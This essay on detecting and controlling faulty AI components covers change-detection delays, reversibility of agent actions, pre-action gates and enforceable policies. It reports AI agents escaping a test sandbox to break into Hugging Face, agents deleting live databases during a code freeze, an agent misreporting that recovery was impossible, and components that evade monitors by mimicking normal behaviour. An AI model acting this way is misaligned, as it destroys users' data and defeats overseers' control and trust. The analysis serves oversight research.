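Another remedy is to make the system tolerate a fault for longer, as a small abstract example in Qiu and Kumar's paper shows. In normal operation, event *a* happens once and is followed by any number of *b*s. After a fault, *a* happens twice before the *b*s begin. One monitor detects only *a* and the other detects only *b*. If the second *a* is already unsafe, the condition fails, because just before it one monitor has detected a single *a* and the other has detected nothing, as in any normal run. If the system becomes unsafe only at the next *b*, the first monitor detects the second *a* in time to identify the fault. The two cases differ only in the safety limit. For the shop, the equivalent is to keep the backups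 until after the complaints would arrive.

Detecting the fault in time helps only if someone can then stop what comes next. Paoli, Sartini and Lafortune (2008), in *A fault tolerant architecture for supervisory control of discrete event systems*, define a stricter property, safe controllability, which requires that the controller can still block at least one event after the detection and before the forbidden sequence is complete. The shop meets this requirement if the engineer can halt the overwriting, but not if the backups belong to an outside supplier whose schedule nobody at the shop can change. Events in these models have no duration, so in practice the engineer must also act quickly enough to block the event.

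A sensor also helps only if somebody responds to it. Emails to Knight Capital's staff showed a sign of the fault before the first bad order, but the staff didn't read them.

Safety may not require detecting every fault quickly. In *Verification of Pattern-Pattern Diagnosability in Partially Observed Discrete Event Systems*, Ma, Tong and Seatzu consider a robot that sometimes picks up the wrong part. If it then takes the upper track, observers may never find out, but no harm follows. If it takes the lower track, its first move there reveals the mistake before it can finish the dangerous sequence. The system fails the usual test because the fault can stay hidden indefinitely, but it passes the test they propose, which requires only that the fault be detected before a critical sequence is complete. Likewise, a rule that fails only when two customers share a name and a postcode could sit in a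 shop's software for years without harm if no two customers ever did.

All these results start from a complete model of the system, including its possible faults. Lafortune and colleagues recall that building such models took considerable effort even for a heating system, where a valve can stick open or closed and a pump can fail on or off. Nobody has a comparable list of faults for a language model, which is probably the clearest way opacity slows detection. The engineer doesn't know which mistakes the coder might make, so they don't know which sensors to install. Drexler's fixed interfaces would help because they reduce the number of things that can pass between components and that a monitor must therefore recognise.

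### Why the alarm can't simply be quicker

In the small automaton, a complaint proves that the change was faulty. Customers of a real shop also complain about changes that work correctly, so an engineer who reacted to every complaint would keep interrupting a working pipeline. Statisticians study this trade-off between delay and false alarms as quickest change detection.

E. S. Page proposed the standard method in 1954. It keeps a running score, S, and updates it after each observation x:

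S_n = max(0, S_(n−1) + ln(P_faulty(x_n) / P_normal(x_n)))

P_faulty and P_normal are the probabilities of an observation with and without the fault. Evidence of a fault raises a running score, and evidence of normal operation lowers it, but never below zero. The alarm sounds when the score reaches a threshold.

Suppose 2 per cent of the shop's changes normally draw a complaint, and 11 per cent do once the coder becomes faulty. A change that draws a complaint adds about 1.70 to the score, and one that doesn't subtracts about 0.10. If the company wants at least 10,000 changes between false alarms on average, it can set the threshold at ln(10,000), or about 9.2. Six complaints in a row would set off the alarm, while about 18 changes without a complaint would cancel the effect of a single one.

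Once the fault is present, the score rises on average by about 0.1 per change. This average rise is D, which measures how far faulty behaviour differs from normal behaviour (its technical name is the Kullback–Leibler divergence). If γ is the average number of observations between false alarms, the average delay is roughly

ln(γ) / D = 9.2 / 0.1 ≈ 92 changes

Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, when false alarms are rare, no method with the same false alarm rate can do much better in the worst case. At ten changes a day, 92 changes take about nine days, but the shop overwrites its clean backup after seven.

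The company could halve the delay by accepting more false alarms. With one every 100 changes instead of every 10,000, the formula gives a delay of 46 changes, or just under five days. But the engineer would then have to investigate a false alarm every ten days instead of once in almost three years, and staff who investigate false alarms that often may stop taking the alarm seriously.

A better signal shortens the detection delay more than a lower threshold does. In the table, γ stays at 10,000 and the normal complaint rate at 2 per cent, while the rate at which faulty changes draw complaints varies.

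| Faulty changes that draw a complaint (%) | D | Changes before the alarm | Time at ten changes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.10 | 92 | 9 days |
| 5 | 0.016 | 570 | 8 weeks |
| 3 | 0.0022 | 4,200 | 14 months |

The check on dates of birth would make D much larger, because faulty merges would nearly always trigger it and sound ones seldom would. A higher rate of changes would also shorten the delay in hours, but it would not reduce the number of changes to check. At 1,000 changes a day, the alarm in the first row would come after about two hours, well within the seven-day window. By then the shop would still have installed about 92 changes from the faulty coder.

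Overseers should usually expect longer delays than these in practice, because the formula assumes that they know the complaint rates with and without the fault and that the fault begins abruptly. When a pipeline drifts over several months, D starts near zero and grows slowly, so the alarm may come long after the first harm.

A component that imitates normal behaviour also lowers D. If it does harm only in ways that produce no more complaints than usual, D for complaints is zero, and watching complaints for longer won't reveal the harm. Overseers would need a signal that the component can't keep at its normal level while doing the harm.

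### Telling two faults apart

Page's method raises an alarm without identifying the faulty component. In 1995, Igor Nikiforov extended the theory to detection with isolation, where the method must also identify the correct fault from a known list. To avoid both false alarms and misidentified faults, the method has to distinguish each fault from normal behaviour and from every other fault on the list. The delay is roughly ln(γ) divided by the smallest difference it has to detect.

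Suppose a faulty coder and a faulty researcher each differ from normal behaviour by D = 0.1. Both faults lead to wrongly merged accounts and similar complaints, so they differ from each other by only 0.01. Detecting that something is wrong takes about 92 observations, but identifying the faulty component takes about 920, or about three months at ten changes a day.

This limit applies only to overseers who keep watching the same signal. If an engineer reads the messages between the components or runs tests on a copy of the shop, a few hours of work may show which component is at fault when months of complaints would not. The calculation still shows why an alarm system that works well for stopping a whole pipeline may be far too slow for choosing which component to remove.

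### Hugging Face in July 2026

The time taken to notice the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents can be measured separately from the time taken to attribute it. Most of the dates come from a Reuters investigation, summarised in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent hacked Hugging Face, went undetected for days*, and from the programmer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face*.

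| July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 9 | An agent first tries to leave OpenAI's isolated test environment |
| 11–13 | The agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| 18–19 | OpenAI staff find signs of the escape in internal logs |
| 20 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face and realises that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 | OpenAI makes its role public |

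Hugging Face noticed the attack first and, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, ended it two days later. If the other dates are right, Hugging Face detected the intrusion on or about the first day. OpenAI took about nine days from then to learn that its agents were the attackers.

Hugging Face could see the harm but didn't know its source. OpenAI had logs that could have identified the source, but it hadn't noticed the harm. According to Reuters' sources, OpenAI made the connection only after Hugging Face's public notice of 16 July. Until then, OpenAI's ability to switch off its agents depended on Hugging Face's willingness to disclose an embarrassing incident.

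According to Willison, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether it was affected, but Reuters dates the first communication about the incident to around 20 July. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters report contained several inaccuracies but didn't identify them. OpenAI's technical report states that the company detected the agents' unexpected behaviour and investigated it. That is compatible with the search of the logs on 18 and 19 July, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI would have found the connection without the notice.

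One reason for the delay may be the volume of data. People familiar with OpenAI's training told Reuters that the company often runs many evaluations at once and that staff sometimes struggle to monitor the results. The delay may also have been longer because the agents were taking a test of their hacking skills. Conduct that would stand out in an ordinary job could have looked normal in their logs, in which case D, in change detection terms, would have been small.

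By 20 July, removal could no longer affect the intrusion, because Hugging Face had ended it a week earlier. According to Willison's timeline, OpenAI asked for help revoking the Hugging Face credentials it had found during its investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI had begun to revoke other affected credentials only the day before.

Revoking a credential prevents further use of it, but whoever used it may still have the information they read. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face's first notice reported access to limited internal datasets and service credentials, and its fuller reconstruction of 27 July added findings about customers' content. Acting against the agents was still worthwhile, because they might have gone on to other targets. OpenAI reported that they had also used publicly exposed credentials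 belonging to other organisations.

The search for causes lasted much longer than the attack. Dubach records that Hugging Face later corrected what it had said about the length of the campaign and the datasets, and on 30 July its account of which outside parties had been involved. OpenAI's 37-page report appeared on 26 August, together with a 91-page analysis by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked the two organisations to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

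That analysis came 44 days after the intrusion ended. Hugging Face hadn't needed it to stop the attack, because it could shut the intruders out of its own systems without knowing whose agents they were.

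## Actions that removal cannot undo

Hugging Face shut the intruding agents out of its systems, but that didn't take back the data they had already read. Other actions look just as final but can be undone, so "irreversible" needs an exact definition.

An action is reversible with respect to a state s, an actor p, a budget c and a deadline d if p can restore s before d at a cost of at most c. An engineer has to specify all four before judging whether an action is reversible.

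Suppose the shop's deployer deletes the table of customer orders at noon, and the last backup dates from midnight. Restoring the backup reverses the deletion if s is the table as it stood at midnight, but not if s includes the morning's orders. The engineer may have permission to restore backups even if the deployer doesn't. A restore that takes an hour may be soon enough for the accounts department but too late for a parcel that had to leave at half past twelve.

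An action is fully irreversible only if nobody is both able and willing to undo it without unacceptable expense, effort or harm. If the deployment component was the only one with permission to restore backups, switching it off makes the repair a little harder.

### Two sets of classes

Two papers sort an agent's actions by how far someone can undo them. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) deals with users who change their minds while an agent is working. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) aims to provide a vocabulary for deciding which actions an agent may take alone. Their classes correspond roughly as follows:

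| What someone can do afterwards | Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing needs undoing | Idempotent | R0, no effect |
| Restore the earlier state exactly | Reversible | R1, restorable |
| Reach an acceptable equivalent at a limited, known cost | Compensable | R2, compensable |
| Recover only with a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Compensable or irreversible, depending on the cost | R3, hard to recover |
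| Neither recall the effect nor make up for it | Irreversible | R4, irreversible |

Zhai and colleagues distinguish the agent's context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from the state of the outside world, which often can't be restored so easily. They prove that an irreversible action makes it impossible to meet any later request that conflicts with it, and that a compensable action always has some cost to put right. Both results follow directly from the definitions, which already include these costs. No better model or planner can lower the costs once the agent has acted. To reduce them, a company has to change the tools, for example by adding a cancellation function, or move the irreversible steps to the end of the job.

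One proposed rule for rollback is to return to the point just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instruction. In tests with simulated tools, this gave results about as good as starting from scratch and discarded 14.6 times fewer steps. But the rule uses the user's new instruction to locate the conflict. After an unexplained fault, an engineer would first have to find the earliest bad step, and the best attribution methods identify it only about a quarter of the time on long runs.

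Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the full earlier state, the actor must already be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

### Four actions by the deployer

Suppose the deployer deletes a table that has a backup, deletes the only copy of a table, sends a payment to the wrong supplier, or publishes customers' home addresses. The two schemes would classify these actions roughly as follows.

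| Action | Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a table that has a backup | Reversible, or compensable if the backup is out of date | R1 if the deployer can restore it, R3 if an engineer must |
| Deletes the only copy | Irreversible | R4 |
| Sends a payment | Irreversible once it has settled | R2 if a refund is certain and its cost known, R3 if the recipient must agree |
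| Publishes private data | Unclear | R4 |

Restoring from a backup is the easiest case, but it can also erase later work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and a second writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the whole file from a saved copy erased both edits in all four versions of the test. A procedure that compared the saved copy with both later versions could remove the agent's edit and keep the second writer's. When both edits changed the same line, the procedure left the file unchanged so that someone could resolve the conflict.

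They found the same problem in a small database. An agent created a table, someone else added a row, and deleting the table to undo the agent's action deleted the row too. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started, so a check against the original state would have passed. Restoring the shop's customer records after a week of bad merges would likewise erase that week's orders, because the clean copy contains none of them.

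The two schemes agree about the only copy. The uncertainty is whether it really is the only one, since somebody else may hold a copy that the company has forgotten or never knew about.

Payments show why cost and willingness belong in the definition. Zhai and colleagues give a settled transaction as an example of an irreversible action. This seems too strict when the recipient is a long-standing supplier who will return the money the same afternoon, but it is about right when the recipient is a fraudster who has emptied the account. The deployer issues the same command in both cases and may not know which kind of recipient it is paying.

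Publishing private data is the hardest of the four for a scheme built on inverse actions. The deployer can restore the shop's server to its exact earlier state by deleting the page, but readers may still know a customer's address. Zhai and colleagues list an email followed by a correction as compensable, which works if the email gave the wrong opening hours but not if it disclosed the address. Whether publication is compensable or irreversible depends on whether "the state of the world" includes what people know, which they don't specify in their definition.

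Waghmare and Sufi class deliberately sending content to outsiders as R4, even if the sender can delete the message, and a company may not lower that class because it has a backup. This rule is the better treatment, but it doesn't cover actions that merely cause a notification as a side effect. They class those actions by how well someone can restore the underlying change. If the deployer corrects an address on an order and the shop's software emails the new address to the wrong customer, the correction may count as restorable even though the email is not.

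Sorting actions into classes in advance also leaves room for disagreement. Sufi used AI assistance to review 150 tools and rated 148 of them. His ratings matched the pair's draft labels in 75 cases, were higher in 67 and lower in six. Many of the differences came from assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders might have seen the change. He approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI had proposed them, so the figures don't measure accuracy. They do suggest that two people can't be expected to give the same rating unless the company has written down its assumptions.

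### Rollback in research on agents with memory

Agents that keep information between jobs need rollback more than most agents do, because one bad record can influence many later actions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on such agents and finds that only 27, about 6 per cent, provide any rollback mechanism, while 269 deal with retrieving stored information. None of the 435 reports how often recovery from errors in stored information succeeded or what resources it took.

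The 27 works cover three different operations. Suppose the shop's planner has stored a note that customers with the same name and postcode are duplicates. Deleting the note repairs the planner's memory, and cancelling a half-finished clean-up that relied on the note repairs the job. Neither undoes outside effects, which is the third operation. That would mean separating accounts that the deployer has already merged, or recalling a parcel sent to the wrong person. Ding and colleagues think that almost certainly fewer than 27 of the works can undo such effects.

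They describe their figures as estimates within the works they chose, but they searched especially hard for research on rollback and related controls, so a lack of searching is unlikely to explain the imbalance. A more serious limit is that they counted research works, while most companies keep their data in ordinary databases with their own recovery features. An agent with no rollback may therefore damage a database that has very good rollback.

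### Lost data that came back

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business community SaaStr, during a freeze on changes. In posts that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote that Replit had assured him rollback was impossible and that all versions of the database were gone. He then reported that the rollback had worked. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent had given him the wrong information and that he recovered the data manually. He suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or lacked the right information about the recovery options.

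The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that included database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised to improve rollback and automatically separate live databases from development ones. Replit now lets customers restore a live database to an earlier point in time, up to seven days back on the Core plan, according to its guide *Data recovery*.

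The loss was reversible, but it looked permanent for a while because Lemkin relied on the agent that had caused it. Overseers should check the backups themselves, since an agent's account of what can be recovered can be as unreliable as its account of why it acted.

A second, more complicated case involved PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses and kept its data with the cloud provider Railway. On 24 April 2026 (the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*), the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database while working on a test version of the software. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, reported that the agent ran into a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume that it wrongly thought belonged only to the test version. One command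 deleted the data and the backups on the same volume in nine seconds.

After the deletion, the newest backup PocketOS could find was three months old. Its founder, Jer Crane, spent hours helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered all the data, although the command had run "with no way to undo it", as Abdelwahab wrote for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway keeps separate copies off site in case of disasters, and the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable in its interface. Railway has since changed the command to keep deleted data for 48 hours.

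Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. The deleted data was recovered, but rental companies could not get back the hours they had spent on emergency work.

Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer ran the same command by hand and deleted the wrong volume. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The thread closed with no sign that the data was recovered. Railway may have had no usable copy this time, or perhaps nobody looked for one. Either way, the customer couldn't undo the deletion alone, so whether it could be reversed depended on what Railway was able and willing to do.

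A third customer, who had deleted the tables inside a working database, again by hand, read Railway's account of the PocketOS recovery and hoped for the same help. The accepted reply in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* was that Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a whole volume, not commands inside a database. The data might therefore have been easier to recover if the customer had deleted the whole volume.

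Deleted data cannot always be recovered. In July 2026, according to the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that wiped a finished season from a production server. That loss may be total. If the raw footage survives, editors could cut the season again, but probably not in time for the planned broadcast.

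These few cases show how much recovery depended on copies that somebody had made beforehand. They made the news because they were dramatic, so we can't tell from them how often lost data is recovered.

### When correction afterwards is enough

In 2021, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a setting in which it is enough to correct an AI system after it makes mistakes. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. Much the same condition applies to replacing a component instead of retraining the system.

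Suppose the system makes T decisions. U_t(y) is the expected value of the outcome if the system produces output y at step t and behaves well at every later step. The greatest possible difference in U_t between two outputs is at most ρ, so ρ limits the damage of one decision. The delay k is the number of decisions before the system can learn from an earlier one. Christiano's aim is a total result that falls short of a well-behaved system's by no more than

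O(ρk√T)

where O means "at most some constant times". This is useful only if ρk, the damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

Because U_t assumes good behaviour from the next step on, ρ leaves out any harm that good later decisions would repair, except for the resources the repair uses. Mistakenly merging two accounts therefore counts for little while a clean backup exists. Deleting the only copy counts for the full value of the data, and so does letting the last clean backup expire, which looks like routine housekeeping but makes the earlier loss permanent.

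If one decision can do at most $100 of damage and a medium-sized shop retrains after 500 decisions, ρk is $50,000, which the shop could probably absorb. If one of those 500 decisions could instead cost $50 million, perhaps by publishing the whole customer database, the average limit per decision is about $100,000. But ρ has to cover the worst decision, so it rises to $50 million and ρk rises to $25 billion. This overstates the possible loss, which is just over $50 million because only one decision can do that much damage. The shop still could not survive that loss, and retraining afterwards would not recover the money.

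For removal, k is the number of decisions a component makes before overseers replace it. If the component makes ten changes a day, and overseers take five days to notice a fault and one more to trace it, k is 60 and ρk is $6,000. Better monitoring and attribution reduce k, but the company can lower ρ only by limiting what a single decision can do.

### What the bound leaves unproved

Because of the square root in Christiano's bound, the total shortfall grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the average shortfall per decision approaches zero, though this can take a long time. If the hidden constant is 1, the bound on the average is ρk/√T. With ρ = $100 and k = 500, it falls below $100 only after k², or 250,000, decisions. Until then the bound adds no information, because no decision can cost more than $100. A company that retrained after every 50 decisions (k = 50) would reach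 that point after 2,500 decisions.

Christiano derives the bound by splitting the total shortfall into single steps:

total shortfall = Σ [U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t)]

Here y_t is what the system did and y*_t is what a well-behaved system would have done in the same position. He then uses a standard result about stochastic gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks through many small adjustments. The result is that the method keeps a sum of this kind within the order of √T if the loss function, which measures how badly the system is doing, is convex. A convex function is shaped like a single bowl, so going downhill always leads towards the lowest point.

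The result does not cover neural networks, because their loss functions are not convex. Christiano still expects a similar bound to hold, because the well-behaved system in the comparison also has to be trained, and anything that hampers training hurts both systems. He presents this as a heuristic argument and was prepared to change his mind if the evidence contradicted it.

The derivation also assumes that overseers can score every output by its true U_t. Christiano accepts that they can't, since the best decision may depend on facts that nobody learns for years. In the shop, a wrong merge that nobody complains about would enter the training data as a success. The low-stakes condition also excludes systems that can quickly corrupt their own training or take control away from people, which is the possibility that most worries many safety researchers. The bound therefore describes conditions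 under which correction afterwards could be enough, but it doesn't show that any real pipeline meets them.

### How rare irreversible steps are

A defender of removal can reply that a single step rarely has irreversible effects. Most serious harms take many steps, and overseers who notice the early steps can switch off the component before the last one.

The available count gives this reply little support. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that software developers offer to AI agents. They classed 333 as having no effect on the outside world and 115 as irreversible, more than half of the 203 that do have an effect. But they label each tool by the broadest thing it can do, so a general database command counts as irreversible even if an agent uses it only for harmless updates. Their labels are drafts made with AI assistance, and a count of tools doesn't show how often agents use each one.

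Irreversible steps may account for most of the expected loss even if they are rare. If one decision in a million costs $50 million, it adds $50 to the average cost of a decision, which is half the maximum cost of an ordinary decision in the example above. A pipeline that makes 1,000 decisions a day would reach a million in under three years.

The argument that some irreversible harms take many steps is stronger. An attack or a fraud often needs a lot of preparation, and removing the component during that preparation can prevent the harm. This works only if the steps are slow enough and somebody recognises where they are leading. The PocketOS agent had to find a credential and write a command before it deleted anything, but each step could have been part of ordinary work, and the deletion took seconds.

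The objection therefore narrows the argument against relying on removal but does not refute it. For most of what the shop's pipeline does, removal and a good backup may be enough. If the exceptions are few, checking them before they take effect should take little work.

### Harm from many small steps

Christiano warns that low stakes do not make a situation safe. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI systems could still make that world much worse, one piece at a time, if people didn't understand what the pieces were doing.

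A sequence of actions can become impossible to undo even if each action had an exact inverse when it was taken, because an inverse that is available today may not be available next month. Other people build on the result, as the second writer did in the file experiment, and copies expire, as the shop's nightly backups do after a week. Someone can undo the whole sequence, working back from the last action to the first, only if every inverse is still available.

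Actions that are easy to reverse individually can also be impractical to reverse in bulk. If it takes ten minutes to separate two merged accounts, separating 50,000 pairs would take one person more than four years of full-time work, and the company may never be able to undo them all.

Ding and colleagues cite research in which routine interactions gradually weaken the limits on agents with memory, so that the agents do more and more without asking for confirmation. Wiping an agent's memory may restore its earlier caution, but it won't undo what the agent has already done.

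Retraining would correct gradual harm only if the scores used to train the system were lower when it did damage. If overseers approve each small step because they can't see where the steps are leading, retraining on their approval teaches the system to take more of them. Opacity causes a different problem here than in the search for a faulty component, because there may be no failure to investigate until the change is too large to reverse.

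Harm that accumulates gradually leaves more time for removal than sudden harm does, since months may pass before it becomes permanent. But alarms are slowest to detect gradual drift. Drift is a greater problem for any control that checks actions one at a time, because a check that rightly passes one merge as reversible will pass the next 50,000 for the same reason. The shop would also need a limit on the total, such as requiring the deployer to stop after merging 500 accounts until someone has compared a sample with a clean backup.

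## Control before the action and its costs

Prior control can work on opaque components because it checks their proposed actions, which are usually easier to understand than the reasons behind them. An engineer can see which table a command would delete, and whether a backup exists, without knowing anything about the network that wrote the command. Similarly, a limit of 500 merges works even if nobody knows why the deployer merges accounts, because the software that enforces the limit only has to count merges.

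*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) bases a design for AI agents on this idea. Its check treats a request to delete a file the same way whether an attacker has hijacked the model, the model's goal leaves out something people care about, or the model has misunderstood the user. The shop could therefore block a bad merge without settling whether the coder or the planner was at fault. But it would have to check sound actions as well as harmful ones, whereas removal takes little work until something fails.

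### Permissions, stages, delays and snapshots

The simplest way to control a component beforehand is to limit its permissions, since it can't misuse a tool it doesn't have. In OpenParallax, the software that implements Fokou's design, the language model can't open files or run commands. It sends proposals to a separate program, which checks them and carries out the ones that pass. When the model hands part of a task to a helper, the helper gets only the tools for that part and can't load others. The shop could likewise let the researcher read the customer database but not write to it. Permissions help less with the deployer, which has to change live records to do its job and can use the same permission to make a wrong merge.

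A staged release limits the harm that permitted actions can do. The shop could apply a new matching rule to 100 customers first and to everyone else a week later. If the rule harms one customer in 50, there is an 87 per cent chance that it will harm at least one of the first 100. If it harms one in 10,000, the chance is 1 per cent, so the first stage will almost certainly reveal no problem.

Delaying an action leaves time to cancel it, but this helps only if new information arrives during the delay, and often nobody sees a sign of harm until the harm occurs. If the shop holds every merge for two days, customers have nothing to complain about until the merge happens. The 48-hour hold that Railway introduced after the PocketOS deletion avoids this problem because the data becomes unavailable immediately, so the customer notices before Railway destroys it.

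A snapshot is a copy of whatever an action is about to change. It can make an irreversible action reversible, provided the component can't also delete the copy. OpenParallax saves each file before an agent overwrites or deletes it, in a place the agent can't write to. By default, it keeps 100 snapshots for up to 30 days. That may be enough on one person's computer, but a component that overwrote 1,000 files a day would reach the limit in under two and a half hours. Snapshots can't undo sending an email, and Fokou recommends human approval for irreversible actions that reach the outside world.

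### Three gates and their results

When the shop can't make an action harmless in any of these ways, it can still add a gate that decides whether to allow it. Of three such systems from 2026, POLAR looks for a way to undo the action, MemTX checks the information it is based on, and Parallax looks for signs of danger in the action itself.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, start from a handwritten list of which actions undo which others. Each entry has a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores close to 1, a cancellation that loses a fee scores less, and an action with no remedy scores 0. Before an agent acts, the software looks for a sequence π of undoing steps u and gives the sequence the score of its weakest step:

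φ(π) = min φ(u)

The gate blocks the action if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.8.

Kang and colleagues tested the gate on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, with six language models as agents. The average task score rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models scored higher with the gate at the airline, but only one did at the retailer. At the retailer, the score of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 0.46 to 0.21, and the gate blocked its attempts to process returns 150 times. Many of those returns may have been what the customer wanted, since an action can be hard to undo without being harmful.

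The task scores don't measure prevented harm, so they can't show how much protection the gate gives. They also don't show that searching for undoing steps is useful. In a separate test with one model at the airline, Kang and colleagues restricted the gate to exact inverses. The airline's list has none, so the gate blocked nearly every change to a booking. The task score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version.

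*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers agents that share a memory, where one agent may act on another's half-finished note. In its system, a new note stays tentative until it passes checks on its source, its period of validity, its conflicts with other notes and the notes it derives from. The system holds back irreversible actions, such as refunds, while a note is still tentative.

In 24 simulated refund episodes, MemTX was the only one of nine methods that caused no harm with any of the five models tested. With GPT-5.5 it also completed every episode, so it didn't avoid harm by refusing to act. The method that had matched it on ordinary tasks completed half the episodes with GPT-5.5 and did harm in a quarter. The sample is small, though, and a method that did harm in one episode in ten would have about an 8 per cent chance of causing none in 24.

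Li and colleagues also report two kinds of case that MemTX failed to handle. In one, an agent copied private information into a shared summary without declaring its source, then acted on the summary. All nine methods failed every such case on every model. In the other, MemTX correctly rejected an outdated note, but the agent resubmitted it in a new transaction, where it no longer counted as late. With three of the five models, no method reliably stopped this.

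Parallax checks each proposed action in up to four stages: fixed rules, then danger patterns together with a small trained classifier, then a separate language model, and finally a person. Fokou's test assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent completely, so he bypassed the agent and fed 280 harmful actions directly into these checks. The default setting blocked 277 of them and none of 50 legitimate actions. The strictest setting blocked all 280 but also 18 of the 50 legitimate ones.

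The gate raised no false alarms in 50 sound actions, but that sample is too small to rule out a troublesome false-alarm rate. A gate that wrongly stopped 5 per cent of sound actions would have an 8 per cent chance of the same result, and it would raise about 50 false alarms a day in a pipeline with 1,000 sound actions a day. Fokou also improved the rules after earlier tests exposed gaps, so the gate may do worse against attacks he didn't think of.

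The three attacks that got through were the deletion of a temporary file, a message to a plausible web address and a command that lists a computer's settings. Each could be innocent or harmful depending on the context. The language model that approved them receives only the proposed action, because the surrounding conversation might contain text an attacker wrote to mislead the model. Withholding the conversation makes the check harder to manipulate, but it also leads to some errors that context would have prevented.

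### Policies that no monitor can enforce

Some rules are beyond the reach of any gate, however well someone builds it. Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considered monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when it is about to break a policy. Let OK(σ) mean that the policy accepts the run σ. Such a monitor can enforce the policy only if three conditions hold:

1. Whether OK(σ) is true depends on that run alone.
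2. If OK(τ) is false for a finite run τ, it is false for every longer run that begins with τ.
3. If OK(σ) is false, it is already false after some finite number of steps.

The second condition is needed because the program might stop before a later step corrects a violation, so the monitor can't let the violation pass. The third guarantees a definite moment at which to intervene. Policies that meet all three conditions are called safety properties, and they forbid some identifiable bad event. A policy must meet these conditions to be enforceable, but some policies that meet them still can't be enforced.

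Rules about access qualify. In Schneider's example, a program may not send messages after it has read a file, and the monitor only has to record whether the program has read one. The shop could use the same rule to stop the deployer from emailing anyone once it has opened customers' payment details.

Rules about what an action reveals do not qualify. Suppose the shop must not reveal that a customer has ordered medicine, but the planner gives such customers earlier delivery slots. A monitor cannot detect the leak from one early slot. It would have to compare that slot with the one the planner would have chosen for the same customer without the medicine, which belongs to a different run.

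A promise that every customer will eventually get a reply isn't a safety property either, because it is never too late to keep it. Adding a 24-hour limit makes it one, but halting the pipeline at the deadline wouldn't produce the reply.

A company can replace an unenforceable policy with a stricter one that a monitor can enforce. A planner without access to customers' orders can't reveal them, but it also can't give a customer an early slot because they ordered frozen food. Schneider notes that the extreme case is a policy that allows nothing. POLAR's near-blanket veto at the airline came close to this.

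His result doesn't cover tools that analyse a program before it runs to work out what it could do in other circumstances. Such tools exist for ordinary code, but nobody can yet do the same for a large neural network in general. The shop could still run the planner twice on a test copy, once with the medicine and once without, and compare the slots, but no number of comparisons would cover every possible order.

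### When waiting pays

Even a perfect gate delays the action. In the 1970s, economists worked out when such a delay is worthwhile, mainly with the environment in mind. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) showed that an irreversible decision carries an easily overlooked loss, because it gives up the chance to use whatever one learns later. The OECD calls the value of the information gained by delaying such a decision quasi-option value. It arises only when the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible and there is something to learn by waiting.

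Suppose an action gains 10 with probability 0.8. Otherwise, it loses 60 if it is irreversible or 5 if it is reversible. Waiting loses 2 but reveals which outcome to expect, so the company acts only when it expects the gain.

| Choice | Nobody can undo the action | Somebody can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7 |
| Wait, then decide | 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6 | 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6 |
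| Never act | 0 | 0 |

The gate pays for the irreversible action, where waiting is worth 6 and acting at once loses 4. For the reversible action, it turns an expected gain of 7 into one of 6. If p is the probability that the action is sound, L the loss when it isn't and c the cost of waiting, then waiting is better than acting at once when

(1 − p)L > c

Here that means a loss above 10. A company that applies the same check to every action therefore wastes money on most of them, so it makes sense to sort actions by what a mistake would cost.

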